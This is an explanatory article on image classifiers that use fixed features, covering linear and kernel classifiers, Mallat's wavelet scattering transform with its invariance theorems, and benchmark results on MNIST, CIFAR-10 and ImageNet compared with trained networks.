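# Image classifiers built on fixed features: wavelet scattering, random filters and neural tangent kernels

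## Fixed features, linear classifiers and the two benchmarks

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all the accurate ones today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of constants. Training sets these constants by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Nobody chooses them by hand, and it is hard to say what any one of them is for.

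A smaller body of work instead fixes most of the computation in advance, as formulas, and uses the labelled examples to set only the last step, a weighted sum. The formulas may come from signal processing, a random number generator, small patches cut out of photographs, or the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. These classifiers are attractive partly because they are easier to analyse mathematically. It is still unclear how accurate they can get, and whether knowing every formula in them makes them transparent, a word with several senses.

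### From pixels to channels

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A 32×32-pixel colour image is therefore a list of 3×32×32 = 3,072 numbers.

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products:

$$(x \star g)(n) = \sum_{c}\sum_{u} g_c(u)\,x_c(n+u)$$

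Here $n$ is a position in the image, $c$ runs over the channels and $u$ over the positions inside the filter. Mathematicians usually write $n-u$, which only flips the filter. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. If the left column holds −1, the middle column 0 and the right column +1, the output is large where the image gets brighter from left to right and zero where the brightness is constant. Each filter's output is a grid of numbers that serves as a new channel, so 64 filters produce 64 channels for the next convolution. To shrink the grids, programs often keep only every second position (a stride of 2) or average over small regions (average pooling).

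A 1×1 convolution has a filter that covers a single pixel. It combines the channels at each pixel without using neighbouring pixels, and its weights are the same at every position. Converting a colour photograph to grey is an example, since each grey value is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values at that pixel. A 1×1 convolution that turns 256 channels into 64 is a 64×256 matrix, so it has 16,384 weights whatever the size of the image.

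### The feature map and the linear classifier

The feature map, written $\Phi$, is the function that turns an image $x$ into the list of numbers that the last step receives. A linear classifier then computes one score per class,

$$s = W\Phi(x) + b,$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. With ten classes and the raw pixels as features, that makes 30,730 numbers to fit.

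The usual way to fit $W$ and $b$ is to convert the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, and assign each training image the penalty $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is its correct class. This penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is close to zero when the correct class gets nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gradient descent then changes $W$ and $b$ in small steps that lower the average penalty. As long as $\Phi$ stays fixed, the average penalty is a convex function of $W$ and $b$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can when a whole network is trained.

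How well the classifier can do therefore depends on $\Phi$, which has to be non-linear. If $\Phi$ were a matrix $A$, then $W(Ax)+b = (WA)x+b$, which is still a linear classifier on the pixels. Convolutions are also linear, so stacking them only produces another linear map unless a non-linear function comes between them, such as the absolute value $|u|$ or the rectifier $\max(u,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

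Fixed features can make a task solvable for a linear classifier when raw pixels don't, even for images of two grey pixels. Suppose the task is to tell flat images from images with an edge. The images (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) have an edge, and (1, 1) is flat. The flat image lies exactly halfway between the other two, so any linear score on the pixels gives it the average of their scores, and no linear classifier can separate it from both. Suppose the classifier instead uses two features, the mean brightness and the absolute difference between the pixels. Both edge images become (1, 1) and the flat image becomes (1, 0), so a threshold on the second feature separates them.

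In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) fitted a linear classifier to raw pixels. Its error was 7.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 60.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. MNIST digits are centred in the frame, so the average "3" still looks like a 3. Objects in CIFAR-10 can appear anywhere in the frame, and the average image of a class is close to a uniform patch of colour, so the class averages differ mainly in tint. Adding one layer of learned filters followed by a non-linearity reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 26.5%.

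Zarka and colleagues also prove that if a linear map can recover $x$ from its non-linear features $\Phi(x)$, then the best linear classifier on $\Phi(x)$ is at least as good as the best one on $x$. This is because any weighting of the pixels can be rewritten as a weighting of the features. But a classifier fitted to a limited number of examples can still get worse as the number of features grows.

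### The same classifier as a kernel

A linear classifier can also be described in terms of similarities between images. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two images as the inner product of their features, $K(x,x') = \langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$, which is the sum of the products of matching features.

Kernel ridge regression builds a predictor from such similarities. Give each training image $x_i$ a target $y_i$, say +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and look for the feature weights $w$ that minimise

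$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where the constant $\lambda > 0$ discourages large weights. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Phi(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{y_i - w\cdot\Phi(x_i)}{\lambda}.$$

So the best weights are a combination of the training images' own features, and each image contributes in proportion to the error that remains on it. The score of a new image $x$ follows at once:

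$$f(x) = w\cdot\Phi(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. Substituting this sum into the formula for $\alpha_i$ removes the features and gives $\alpha = (\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training images and $I$ is the identity matrix. With ten classes, one solves for a separate $\alpha$ using each class's targets, then predicts the class with the highest score.

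The two-pixel images make it possible to check this by hand. Take $\lambda = 1$ and two training images: the flat one, with features (1, 0) and target +1, and an edge image, with features (1, 1) and target −1. The feature view and the kernel view each lead to a pair of equations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}w=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

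The solutions are $w = (1/5, -3/5)$ and $\alpha = (4/5, -3/5)$. A new image with pixels (2.5, 1.5) has features (2, 1). Its score in the feature view is 2·(1/5) − 1·(3/5) = −1/5. Its similarity is 2 to the flat image and 3 to the edge image, so its score in the kernel view is 2·(4/5) − 3·(3/5) = −1/5. The score is negative in both views, so the image is classified as an edge.

(Ridge regression penalises squared errors and not cross-entropy, so in practice the two recipes produce slightly different weights. Both remain linear in the same features.)

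The feature view needs one weight per feature and the kernel view one per training image, so the more convenient view is the one that needs fewer weights. The kernel view works even with infinitely many features, if there is a formula for $K$, but it requires storing the table $\mathbf{K}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the table has 2.5 billion entries, which a large machine can hold. For the 1.28 million of ImageNet, the larger benchmark, it has about 1.6 trillion. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) write in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* that, because of the computation required, nobody knew whether the strong CIFAR-10 results of such kernels would carry over to ImageNet. The formula for $f$ is complete and exact, but it has 50,000 terms for every class on CIFAR-10, so having an exact formula does not necessarily make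 a classifier transparent.

### How much comes from the data

The formula for a feature map can be fixed in advance and still use training data. Thiry and colleagues call a kernel data-driven if its feature map depends on the training set, and data-independent if it doesn't. Wavelet filters and randomly generated filters are data-independent. Using patches of the training images as filters makes a feature map data-driven without using any labels. So does starting with whitening, a rescaling estimated from the training images that removes correlations between pixels.

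When features are trained on labels, gradient descent changes the filters to lower the classification loss. In a fully trained network, it changes every filter. Some hybrid designs keep their spatial filters fixed and learn only the 1×1 convolutions.

Several kernels reached 87–90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thiry and colleagues argue that all of them contained a data-driven step, and that this step, rather than mathematical design alone, was the key to their accuracy. The boundary is slightly blurred, since even in a data-independent kernel they allow a shift and rescaling of each feature, computed from the training set, mainly to help the fitting.

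"Frozen" features, a common term in current work, are different from fixed features. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with 7 billion parameters that is trained on images without labels, then frozen, with a linear classifier fitted to its output. This has the same form as a classifier built on fixed features, a feature map followed by a weighted sum, but gradient descent set the constants in the feature map. It therefore belongs with the learned networks when the question is what formulas alone can do.

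### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The standard split has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The classes are the same size, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Experiments need little compute because the images are small, and most work on fixed features starts with CIFAR-10 and often goes no further.

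ImageNet is much larger, with over 14 million labelled photographs, but the name usually refers to the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition. The competition started in 2010 and retired its classification track in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Growing to See* (2026) gives the subset's size as 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers generally report accuracy on the validation images. At the usual size of 224×224 pixels, each image is a list of 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

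Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, which allows for photographs that show more than one thing. Random guessing gets 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. The new labels raised the accuracy of supervised networks by at most 1.2 points. Label noise can therefore make the ranking among the best networks uncertain, but it cannot explain a gap of tens of points.

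### What trained networks reach

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is the oldest point of comparison. It reaches 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Thiry and colleagues. On ImageNet, the standard public version has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%, as listed in *MAPS* (2026), and the winning 2012 entry had a top-5 error of 16.4%. The 2010 winner, which used features from before deep learning, had a top-5 error of 28.2%, or an accuracy of about 72%.

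ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the family that won the 2015 ImageNet challenge, is the usual target for more ambitious fixed-feature methods. Its ImageNet errors are 30.2% (top-1) and 10.9% (top-5). Zarka and colleagues mention ResNet-18 for both datasets in their abstract, but the 8.8% error they list for CIFAR-10 belongs to ResNet-20, a much smaller network despite its name.

Current networks are far ahead of both. On CIFAR-10, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports up to 99.1% accuracy with a simple classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. On ImageNet, linear classifiers on frozen features reach 88.4% with DINOv3 and 89.3% with PEcore. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) also report 89.3% in *Xray-Visual Models*, after training on more than 15 billion image-text pairs. The highest figure is 91.3%, which Volkov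 and colleagues measured for EVA-02 with the original labels. They left out images with no valid class and merged equivalent classes, which makes the test a little easier.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | arithmetic |
| Linear, on raw pixels | 39.5% | – | – | Zarka and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 89.1% | 56.5% | 83.6% (2012 entry) | Thiry and colleagues; *MAPS*; *Introduction to Computer Vision* |
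| ResNet-20 | 91.2% | – | – | Zarka and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | – | 69.8% | 89.1% | Zarka and colleagues |
| Linear, on frozen DINOv2 | 99.0% | 87.3% | – | *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*; *DINOv3* |
| Linear, on frozen PEcore | – | 89.3% | – | *DINOv3* |

Most of these recent networks were trained on very large collections of outside images, which the fixed-feature methods don't use. ViT-5-L is a fairer comparison on ImageNet because it was trained from scratch on the benchmark's own training images. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that it reaches 86.0% top-1 accuracy, so outside data accounts for only a few points of the gap between ResNet-18 and the best current networks.

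## Wavelet scattering with no learned filters

A scattering transform is structured like a small convolutional network. It filters the image, applies a non-linearity, filters the result again and averages. Its filters are wavelets, short wave-like patterns defined by a known formula, and training doesn't change them. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) developed the theory, and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) used it to build image classifiers.

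### Shifts and small deformations

Two photographs of the same object rarely match pixel by pixel. The object may sit a little further to the left, or look slightly stretched because the camera moved. These changes carry no information about the class but can alter almost every pixel value, so a useful feature map should give nearly the same output when the image shifts. Bruna and Mallat want features that change a little under a small deformation and more under a larger one, because a large enough deformation turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

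To make this precise, give every position $u$ in the image a displacement $\tau(u)$, so that the deformed image is $x_\tau(u) = x(u-\tau(u))$. If $\tau$ is the same everywhere, the image simply shifts. If $\tau(u) = su$ with $s = 0.02$, the image stretches by about 2%. The gradient $\nabla\tau$ measures how quickly the displacement changes from place to place. It is zero for a shift and has size $s$ for the stretch. Mallat asks for a feature map $\Phi$ with

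$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\| \le C\,\|x\|\,\big(\sup|\nabla\tau| + \sup|H\tau|\big),$$

where $H\tau$ stands for the second derivatives of $\tau$ and the constant $C$ is the same for every image of a given size. For a shift the right-hand side is zero, so this condition includes exact translation invariance.

The classical tool for ignoring shifts is the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of stripe patterns, each with a frequency, an amplitude and a phase. Shifting the image changes only the phases, which record where the stripes lie, so the amplitudes, known as the Fourier modulus, stay the same. But even a small stretch can change the amplitudes a lot at high frequencies. If an image is stretched by 2%, a pattern that had 5 stripes across the image now has 4.9 across the same width, and one that had 75 has 73.5. A pattern that fills the image appears in the Fourier modulus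 as a peak roughly one stripe wide, so the peak at 5 moves by only a small fraction of its width, while the peak at 75 moves by more than its width and barely overlaps its old position.

Mallat estimates the distance between the two Fourier moduli at about $|s|\,|\xi|\,\|x\|$ for stripes of frequency $\xi$. Since $\xi$ can be arbitrarily large, no single $C$ can satisfy the condition. Bruna and Mallat show that finding an anchor point in each image and moving it to a standard position is unstable in the same way. The Fourier modulus also loses too much information. For example, a single bright point and a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily, have the same flat modulus.

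### Building the transform

Wavelets avoid the stretching problem because each one covers a whole band of frequencies. The Morlet wavelet that Bruna and Mallat use is a stripe pattern under a bell-shaped window:

$$\psi(u) = C_1\left(e^{iu\cdot\xi}-C_2\right)e^{-|u|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $\xi$ sets the frequency and direction of the stripes and $\sigma$ the width of the window. The constant $C_2$ makes the filter's weights add up to zero, so a uniform patch produces no output. The exponential is complex, which means that the wavelet is really two filters, one with cosine stripes and one with sine stripes a quarter of a period further on. Rotating the wavelet to $L$ angles and enlarging it by powers of two gives the whole family:

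$$\psi_{j,\theta}(u) = 2^{-2j}\,\psi(2^{-j}r_\theta u), \qquad \theta = \ell\pi/L, \quad j = 1,\dots,J,$$

where $r_\theta$ is a rotation. Enlarging a wavelet lowers its frequency and narrows its band by the same factor. The finest wavelets therefore have the widest bands, and a 2% stretch moves any frequency by only a small part of the band it falls in.

The output of a wavelet filter moves when the image moves. Averaging the output over the whole image would remove the position, but the filter's weights add up to zero, so the average is zero for every image. Mallat notes that any other linear translation-invariant function of the output is also zero, so a non-linearity has to come before the averaging.

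The scattering transform uses the complex modulus, $|z| = \sqrt{(\mathrm{Re}\,z)^2+(\mathrm{Im}\,z)^2}$. On a pattern of stripes $\cos(\omega\cdot u)$ within its band, a wavelet filter gives an output proportional to $e^{i\omega\cdot u}$. The real part alternates between positive and negative values, but the modulus is the same at every position and doesn't change when the stripes shift. On a photograph, the modulus is a smooth map of how strongly the image varies at one scale and in one direction around each position.

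Bruna and Mallat require that deforming an image before or after this non-linearity gives the same result. Under a mild smoothness assumption, the non-linearity must then act on each position separately. If it must also preserve the norm and never increase the distance between two inputs, it must be the modulus, up to a constant phase factor.

The next step averages each modulus map with a Gaussian window $\phi_J$ about $2^J$ pixels wide and keeps one value every $2^J$ pixels. Shifting the image by much less than the window's width then barely changes the result. With suitable wavelets, these averages are close to SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor that adds up brightness gradients by direction.

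Averaging also discards information, because it keeps the mean strength in each window and drops the way the strength varies inside it. Take two overlaid stripe patterns with periods of 4 and 5 pixels, both within the band of one wavelet. The modulus of their sum pulses with a period of 20 pixels, since $1/4 - 1/5 = 1/20$, and a wide enough average flattens the pulse. To keep it, the transform treats each modulus map as a new image, filters it with the wavelets again and takes the modulus and the average a second time. The complete output is

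$$\begin{aligned} S^0 &= x\star\phi_J\\ S^1(j_1,\theta_1) &= |x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\phi_J\\ S^2(j_1,\theta_1,j_2,\theta_2) &= \big||x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\psi_{j_2,\theta_2}\big|\star\phi_J, \qquad j_2>j_1. \end{aligned}$$

Bruna and Mallat use two textures with the same Fourier power spectrum to show what the second layer adds. They measured the distance between the textures' coefficients in units of the random variation within one texture. The distance was 1 for the first-order coefficients, which was too small to distinguish the textures, and 5 for the second-order ones.

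In principle one could keep going, with any number of layers and with the scales in any order. Mallat calls each sequence of wavelets a path. Most paths carry almost nothing. A modulus map varies slowly compared with the wavelet that produced it, so a second wavelet of the same or a finer scale has little to respond to. This is why the formula requires $j_2 > j_1$. Long paths are also weak. Bruna and Mallat measured the share of image energy, meaning the sum of squares, at each path length on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes:

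| Window | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels ($J=3$) | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 128 pixels ($J=7$) | 0% | 73.4% | 22.0% | 3.6% |

Coefficients with little energy can still be useful. At a window of 8 pixels, the second-order coefficients hold 1.5% of the energy. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, found that adding second-order coefficients raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.6% to 80.3%. A better reason than low energy for stopping at two layers is that when Bruna and Mallat tried a third on handwritten digits, it improved results only marginally and required much more computation.

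### What Mallat proved

The theorems concern images on a continuous plane and wavelets that satisfy a technical condition. The first is that the transform is non-expansive:

$$\|S_Jx - S_Jy\| \le \|x-y\|.$$

The scattering features of two images are never further apart than the images, so adding noise to an image moves its features by at most the norm of the noise. The wavelets and the averaging window together preserve the norm, and the modulus cannot increase a distance, because $\big||a|-|b|\big| \le |a-b|$. Each layer outputs the averaged signal and passes the modulus of the wavelet coefficients to the next layer. The squared distances in these two parts add up to at most the squared distance between the layer's inputs, so the total over all outputs cannot exceed the squared distance between the images.

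Non-expansiveness alone does not make a feature map useful, since a map that returns zero for every image is also non-expansive. Mallat also proves that $\|S_Jx\| = \|x\|$ when one keeps all paths, so the transform cannot remove variation by shrinking all feature vectors.

The second theorem is translation invariance in the limit. If $x_c$ is the image $x$ shifted by $c$, then

$$\lim_{J\to\infty}\|S_Jx_c - S_Jx\| = 0.$$

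Every transform used in practice has a finite window and is only approximately invariant. A wider window improves the invariance, but Mallat proves that the distance between the features of any two images, including images from different classes, can only shrink or stay the same as $J$ grows. Bruna and Mallat therefore tested several windows on a held-out part of the training set and chose 8 pixels for digits and the full width of the image for textures.

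The third theorem covers deformations. If $|\nabla\tau| \le 1/2$ everywhere and one keeps only paths shorter than $m$, then

$$\|S_Jx_\tau - S_Jx\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty + \|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\max\!\Big(\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty}{\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty},\,1\Big) + \|H\tau\|_\infty\right).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest value over the image and $\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the displacements at two points. A two-layer transform has $m=3$. The term $2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty$ is what remains of the shift, which is 1/8 for a shift of one pixel and a window of 8. The middle term is proportional to the amount of stretching, apart from a logarithm that grows very slowly. It does not depend on frequency, and the Fourier modulus has no such bound. The modulus non-linearity commutes exactly with deformations, so most of the proof is devoted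 to showing that wavelet filtering nearly commutes with them.

Mallat doesn't compute $C$, so the bound describes how the change in the features scales but not how large it is. The theorems guarantee that slightly deformed copies of an image stay close together, but they don't involve classes, so two images of different classes may also end up close together.

(The Morlet wavelets in the experiments satisfy the norm condition only approximately. According to Bruna and Mallat, the squared norm of the wavelet transform lies between 75% and 100% of the image's. The upper limit is enough for non-expansiveness, but the norm is no longer exactly preserved.)

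### Counting the features

With $J$ scales and $L$ angles, each colour produces one averaged image, $JL$ first-order maps, and $L^2$ second-order maps for every pair of increasing scales. The number of channels per colour is therefore

$$1 + JL + L^2\,\frac{J(J-1)}{2}.$$

For CIFAR-10, Zarka and colleagues use $J=3$ and $L=8$. There are three pairs of increasing scales, so each colour has $1 + 24 + 3\times 64 = 217$ channels, of which 192 are second-order, and the three colours together have 651. The window is 8 pixels wide, so each channel of a 32×32 image keeps 4×4 = 16 values. The feature map therefore turns 3,072 pixel values into 651×16 = 10,416 features, about 3.4 times as many.

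The ImageNet version uses $J=4$, which gives $1 + 32 + 6\times 64 = 417$ channels per colour, or 1,251 in all. A 16-pixel window leaves 14×14 = 196 positions on a 224×224 image, so the transform produces 245,196 features from 150,528 pixel values.

Dropping the weak paths keeps the number of coefficients manageable. Zarka and colleagues calculate that a full scattering tree multiplies the size of the data by $L+1/4$ at every scale, where $L$ is the number of angles. With eight angles and three scales, the data grows by a factor of about 560, to 1.7 million coefficients for one CIFAR-10 image.

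Every step so far is a formula. People still have to choose a few settings, namely the wavelet, the number of angles, the window and the number of layers, and they may use training images to do it. The published systems differ mainly in the classifier on top.

### Digits and textures

For the MNIST digits, Bruna and Mallat used six angles and a window of 8 pixels. They compressed the features with a cosine transform, which is a fixed linear map, and tried two classifiers. One of them, the PCA classifier, describes each digit class by its average feature vector and the directions in which the class varies most, up to about 140 of them. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, ignoring differences along that class's directions. This suits scattering features because a small deformation changes them almost linearly, so the deformed versions of a digit lie close to a flat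 surface.

The Gaussian support vector machine (SVM) compares images through the kernel

$$K(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the scattering features $\Phi$ scores a new image with the same kind of weighted sum as kernel ridge regression, but many of the weights are zero. The classifier is not linear in $\Phi$, because the exponential in the kernel adds another non-linearity.

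With all 60,000 training images, the errors were as follows:

| Input to the classifier | PCA classifier | Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Fourier modulus in small windows | 1.80% | 0.80% |
| Scattering, first order | 1.34% | 0.62% |
| Scattering, second order | 0.70% | 0.43% |

A trained convolutional network had an error of 0.53% on the same data. The best scattering classifier made ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits, so the two performed about equally well. Zarka and colleagues later got an error of 0.8% with a logistic classifier, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss.

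The result was even clearer on the CUReT texture database, which contains photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewing angles. With 46 training images per material and the PCA classifier, Bruna and Mallat had an error of 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for first-order features alone, 1% for a Fourier spectrum and 1.53% for the best earlier method they cite.

Digits and textures are close to ideal for this feature map, because most of the variation within a class consists of shifts, small deformations and random texture. Bruna and Mallat already expected photographs of objects to be harder. Two chairs, for example, can differ in ways that no shift, rotation or mild deformation would produce. For such cases, they suggested learning the later layers from data.

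### CIFAR-10

Oyallon and Mallat kept the filters fixed but designed the second layer to account for rotation. Rotating an image rotates its first-order maps and also shifts them along the list of angles. The second layer therefore filters across positions and angles together, using the product of a spatial wavelet and a one-dimensional wavelet over the eight angles. It responds to combinations of directions, such as the two edges that meet at a corner. At three scales, this roto-translation scattering has 409 channels per colour, compared with 217 for the plain version. They don't average over angles, because objects in photographs usually have a normal way up.

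The method next takes the logarithm of every feature, so that a change in lighting adds to the features instead of multiplying them. It then uses the class labels to select features. For each class, an algorithm picks the feature that best predicts membership, removes the part of every other feature that overlaps with it, and repeats. The remaining 2,000 or so features, roughly one in thirty, go to a Gaussian SVM, which reaches 82.3% accuracy.

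Singh and Kingsbury (2017), in *Dual-Tree Wavelet Scattering Network with Parametric Log Transformation for Object Classification*, reached 82.4% with different wavelets that require less computation. They enlarge each image to 64×64 and to 48×48 pixels and transform both versions. After the first layer they apply $\log(U+k_j)$, where $U$ is the modulus map. They choose the constant $k_j$ for each scale from the data, so that the mean and median of the values are nearly equal. They then use the labels to select features and classify the images with a Gaussian SVM. The two sizes give 81.6% and 81.8% separately.

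On CIFAR-10, Singh and Kingsbury's method again beats the roto-translation transform by ten test images. They also claim to beat it on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, but they report 56.7% accuracy there, while Oyallon and Mallat report 56.8% for the roto-translation transform.

*Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (Cheng, Chen and Mallat, 2015) uses a transform built only from additions, subtractions and absolute values. It groups the numbers in pairs and replaces each pair $(a,b)$ with $(a+b,\,|a-b|)$, so (5, 3) becomes (8, 2). The two values can be recovered from the result, but their order can't. Repeating the step $J$ times gives features that depend on groups of $2^J$ numbers. The pairs can come from the geometry of the image or from unlabelled training images. In the second case, the algorithm pairs numbers with similar values, which makes the feature map data-driven.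 Label-based feature selection and a Gaussian SVM again follow the transform.

Zarka and colleagues used the plain transform with a logistic classifier, and their error on CIFAR-10 was 27.7%. That is an accuracy of 72.3%, ten points below the other results:

| Features | Classifier | Labels also used for | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, second order (Zarka and colleagues) | Logistic | Mixing channels down to 512 | 72.3% |
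| Plain, first order (Oyallon and Mallat) | Gaussian SVM | – | 72.6% |
| Plain, second order (Oyallon and Mallat) | Gaussian SVM | – | 80.3% |
| Plain, second order (Oyallon and Mallat) | Gaussian SVM | Selecting features | 81.6% |
| Roto-translation (Oyallon and Mallat) | Gaussian SVM | – | 81.5% |
| Roto-translation (Oyallon and Mallat) | Gaussian SVM | Selecting features | 82.3% |
| Dual-tree, two image sizes (Singh and Kingsbury) | Gaussian SVM | Selecting features | 82.4% |

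Filtering across angles and selecting features explain only two points of the ten-point gap between Oyallon and Mallat's result and that of Zarka and colleagues. Without those steps, Oyallon and Mallat still reach 80.3% with the same kind of transform as Zarka and colleagues, which has two layers, eight angles and a 4×4 grid. The logarithm probably accounts for about one more point, because Singh and Kingsbury gained 0.9 points from theirs, although they apply it at a different stage. Training data doesn't explain the rest, because Zarka and colleagues trained with flipped and randomly cropped copies of the images, which normally raises accuracy.

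Most of the remaining seven points probably come from the Gaussian SVM. This is an inference, because none of these papers compares the two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 features, but MNIST offers some support. On raw MNIST pixels, a linear classifier has an error of 7.4% and a Gaussian SVM 1.4%, so the SVM itself contributes a good deal of non-linearity.

The two pipelines also differ in smaller ways. Oyallon and Mallat convert red, green and blue to one brightness and two colour channels before the transform. Zarka and colleagues insert a learned 1×1 convolution that reduces the 651 channels to 512, and then rescale the channels at each position to a fixed norm. The convolution is linear, so it would add nothing directly before a linear classifier, but with the rescaling in between it could make some difference. The 72.3% therefore comes from a pipeline with one small learned step before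 the classifier.

Scattering with fixed features reaches 72% or 82% on CIFAR-10, depending on what counts as the classifier. A linear classifier on the scattering features gets about 72%. The Gaussian kernel can also be counted as part of the feature map, because it too is a formula, with only its width set from the training images. The best result is then 81.5% when labels are used only to fit the final weights. The 82.3% and 82.4% results also use labels to choose the features.

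### Larger images and more classes

Oyallon and Mallat applied the same transform to other photo datasets, changing little except the image size and the number of selected features. Accuracy was 79.9% on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class, and 43.6% on Caltech-256. The trained networks they cite reached 91.4% and 70.6%, but had been pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, scattering reached 56.8%, compared with 65.4% for the best trained network in their comparison.

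Scattering was more competitive with methods that learn features from unlabelled images. One of these, RFL, was slightly ahead of scattering on CIFAR-10 (83.1%) and behind it on Caltech-101 (75.3%). Different methods of this kind led on the two datasets, so using one fixed transform for both was less of a handicap than one might expect.

Wavelet scattering performs much worse on ImageNet. In experiments by Zarka and colleagues, the plain transform with a logistic classifier had a top-1 accuracy of 27.0%, less than half of AlexNet's 56.5%. Its top-5 error was 54.1%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 ImageNet challenge winner, which did not use deep learning, so deep learning alone doesn't explain the gap.

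The classifier is also large. Zarka and colleagues count 25.9 million learned parameters in this pipeline, compared with 11.7 million in ResNet-18. Nearly all of the 25.9 million must be weights of the final linear classifier, which needs one weight per feature for each of the 1,000 classes. Even 512 channels on the full 14×14 grid would require 100 million weights, so the classifier must have received a coarser grid. A Gaussian SVM might well do better on ImageNet, as it seems to on CIFAR-10, but it would have to compute similarities between far more training images.

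None of these results is recent. The 82.4% dates from 2017 and the ImageNet figures from 2020, when trained networks were already far ahead.

One explanation for the gap, from Oyallon and Mallat, is that their transform handles each colour separately and never recombines information across scales, whereas trained networks combine information across both colours and scales. Zarka and colleagues point to the steps that keep the transform small, which are dropping paths and averaging over phases. A layer of wavelets followed by a rectifier has a linear inverse, so it cannot make the best linear classifier worse, but these steps have no such inverse and can discard differences between classes. On CIFAR-10, the transform does slightly worse than a single layer of learned filters, which had an error of 26.5%. Zarka and colleagues therefore kept the wavelets and replaced the fixed reductions with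 learned ones.

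## Scattering with learned channel mixing

An ordinary convolutional layer both compares neighbouring positions and combines channels. The plain scattering transform uses wavelets to compare positions and leaves almost all of the channel mixing to the final classifier. Several networks built since 2017 keep the wavelets but use the labels to learn how to combine the channels, mostly with 1×1 convolutions. Comparing these networks gives an idea of how much a classifier must learn to match a trained network.

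### Trained layers on top of scattering

In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) fed scattering features to trained layers instead of a linear classifier. An extended version, *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* by Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), describes these hybrid networks in detail.

One hybrid network adds learned layers to the ImageNet version of the transform. Three 1×1 convolutions, each with 1,024 outputs and followed by a rectifier, mix the channels at every position. Three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all inputs, then combine the positions and produce the class scores. Before the fully connected layers, the values at each position describe only a region of about 16×16 pixels. The network still reaches a top-1 accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet in the same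 table. Its top-5 accuracy is 79.6%, half a percentage point lower than AlexNet's.

A linear classifier on scattering features gets about 27% accuracy, so the trained layers add about 30 points. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports 42.0% for a similar stack of fully connected layers placed directly on scattering features, so only about half of the gain comes from the 1×1 convolutions.

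An older method also reaches this level. It computes SIFT descriptors at about 20,000 places in the image and summarises them as a Fisher vector, an encoding fitted to images without using their labels. Oyallon and colleagues report that a linear support vector machine on Fisher vectors has a top-1 accuracy of 54.3%.

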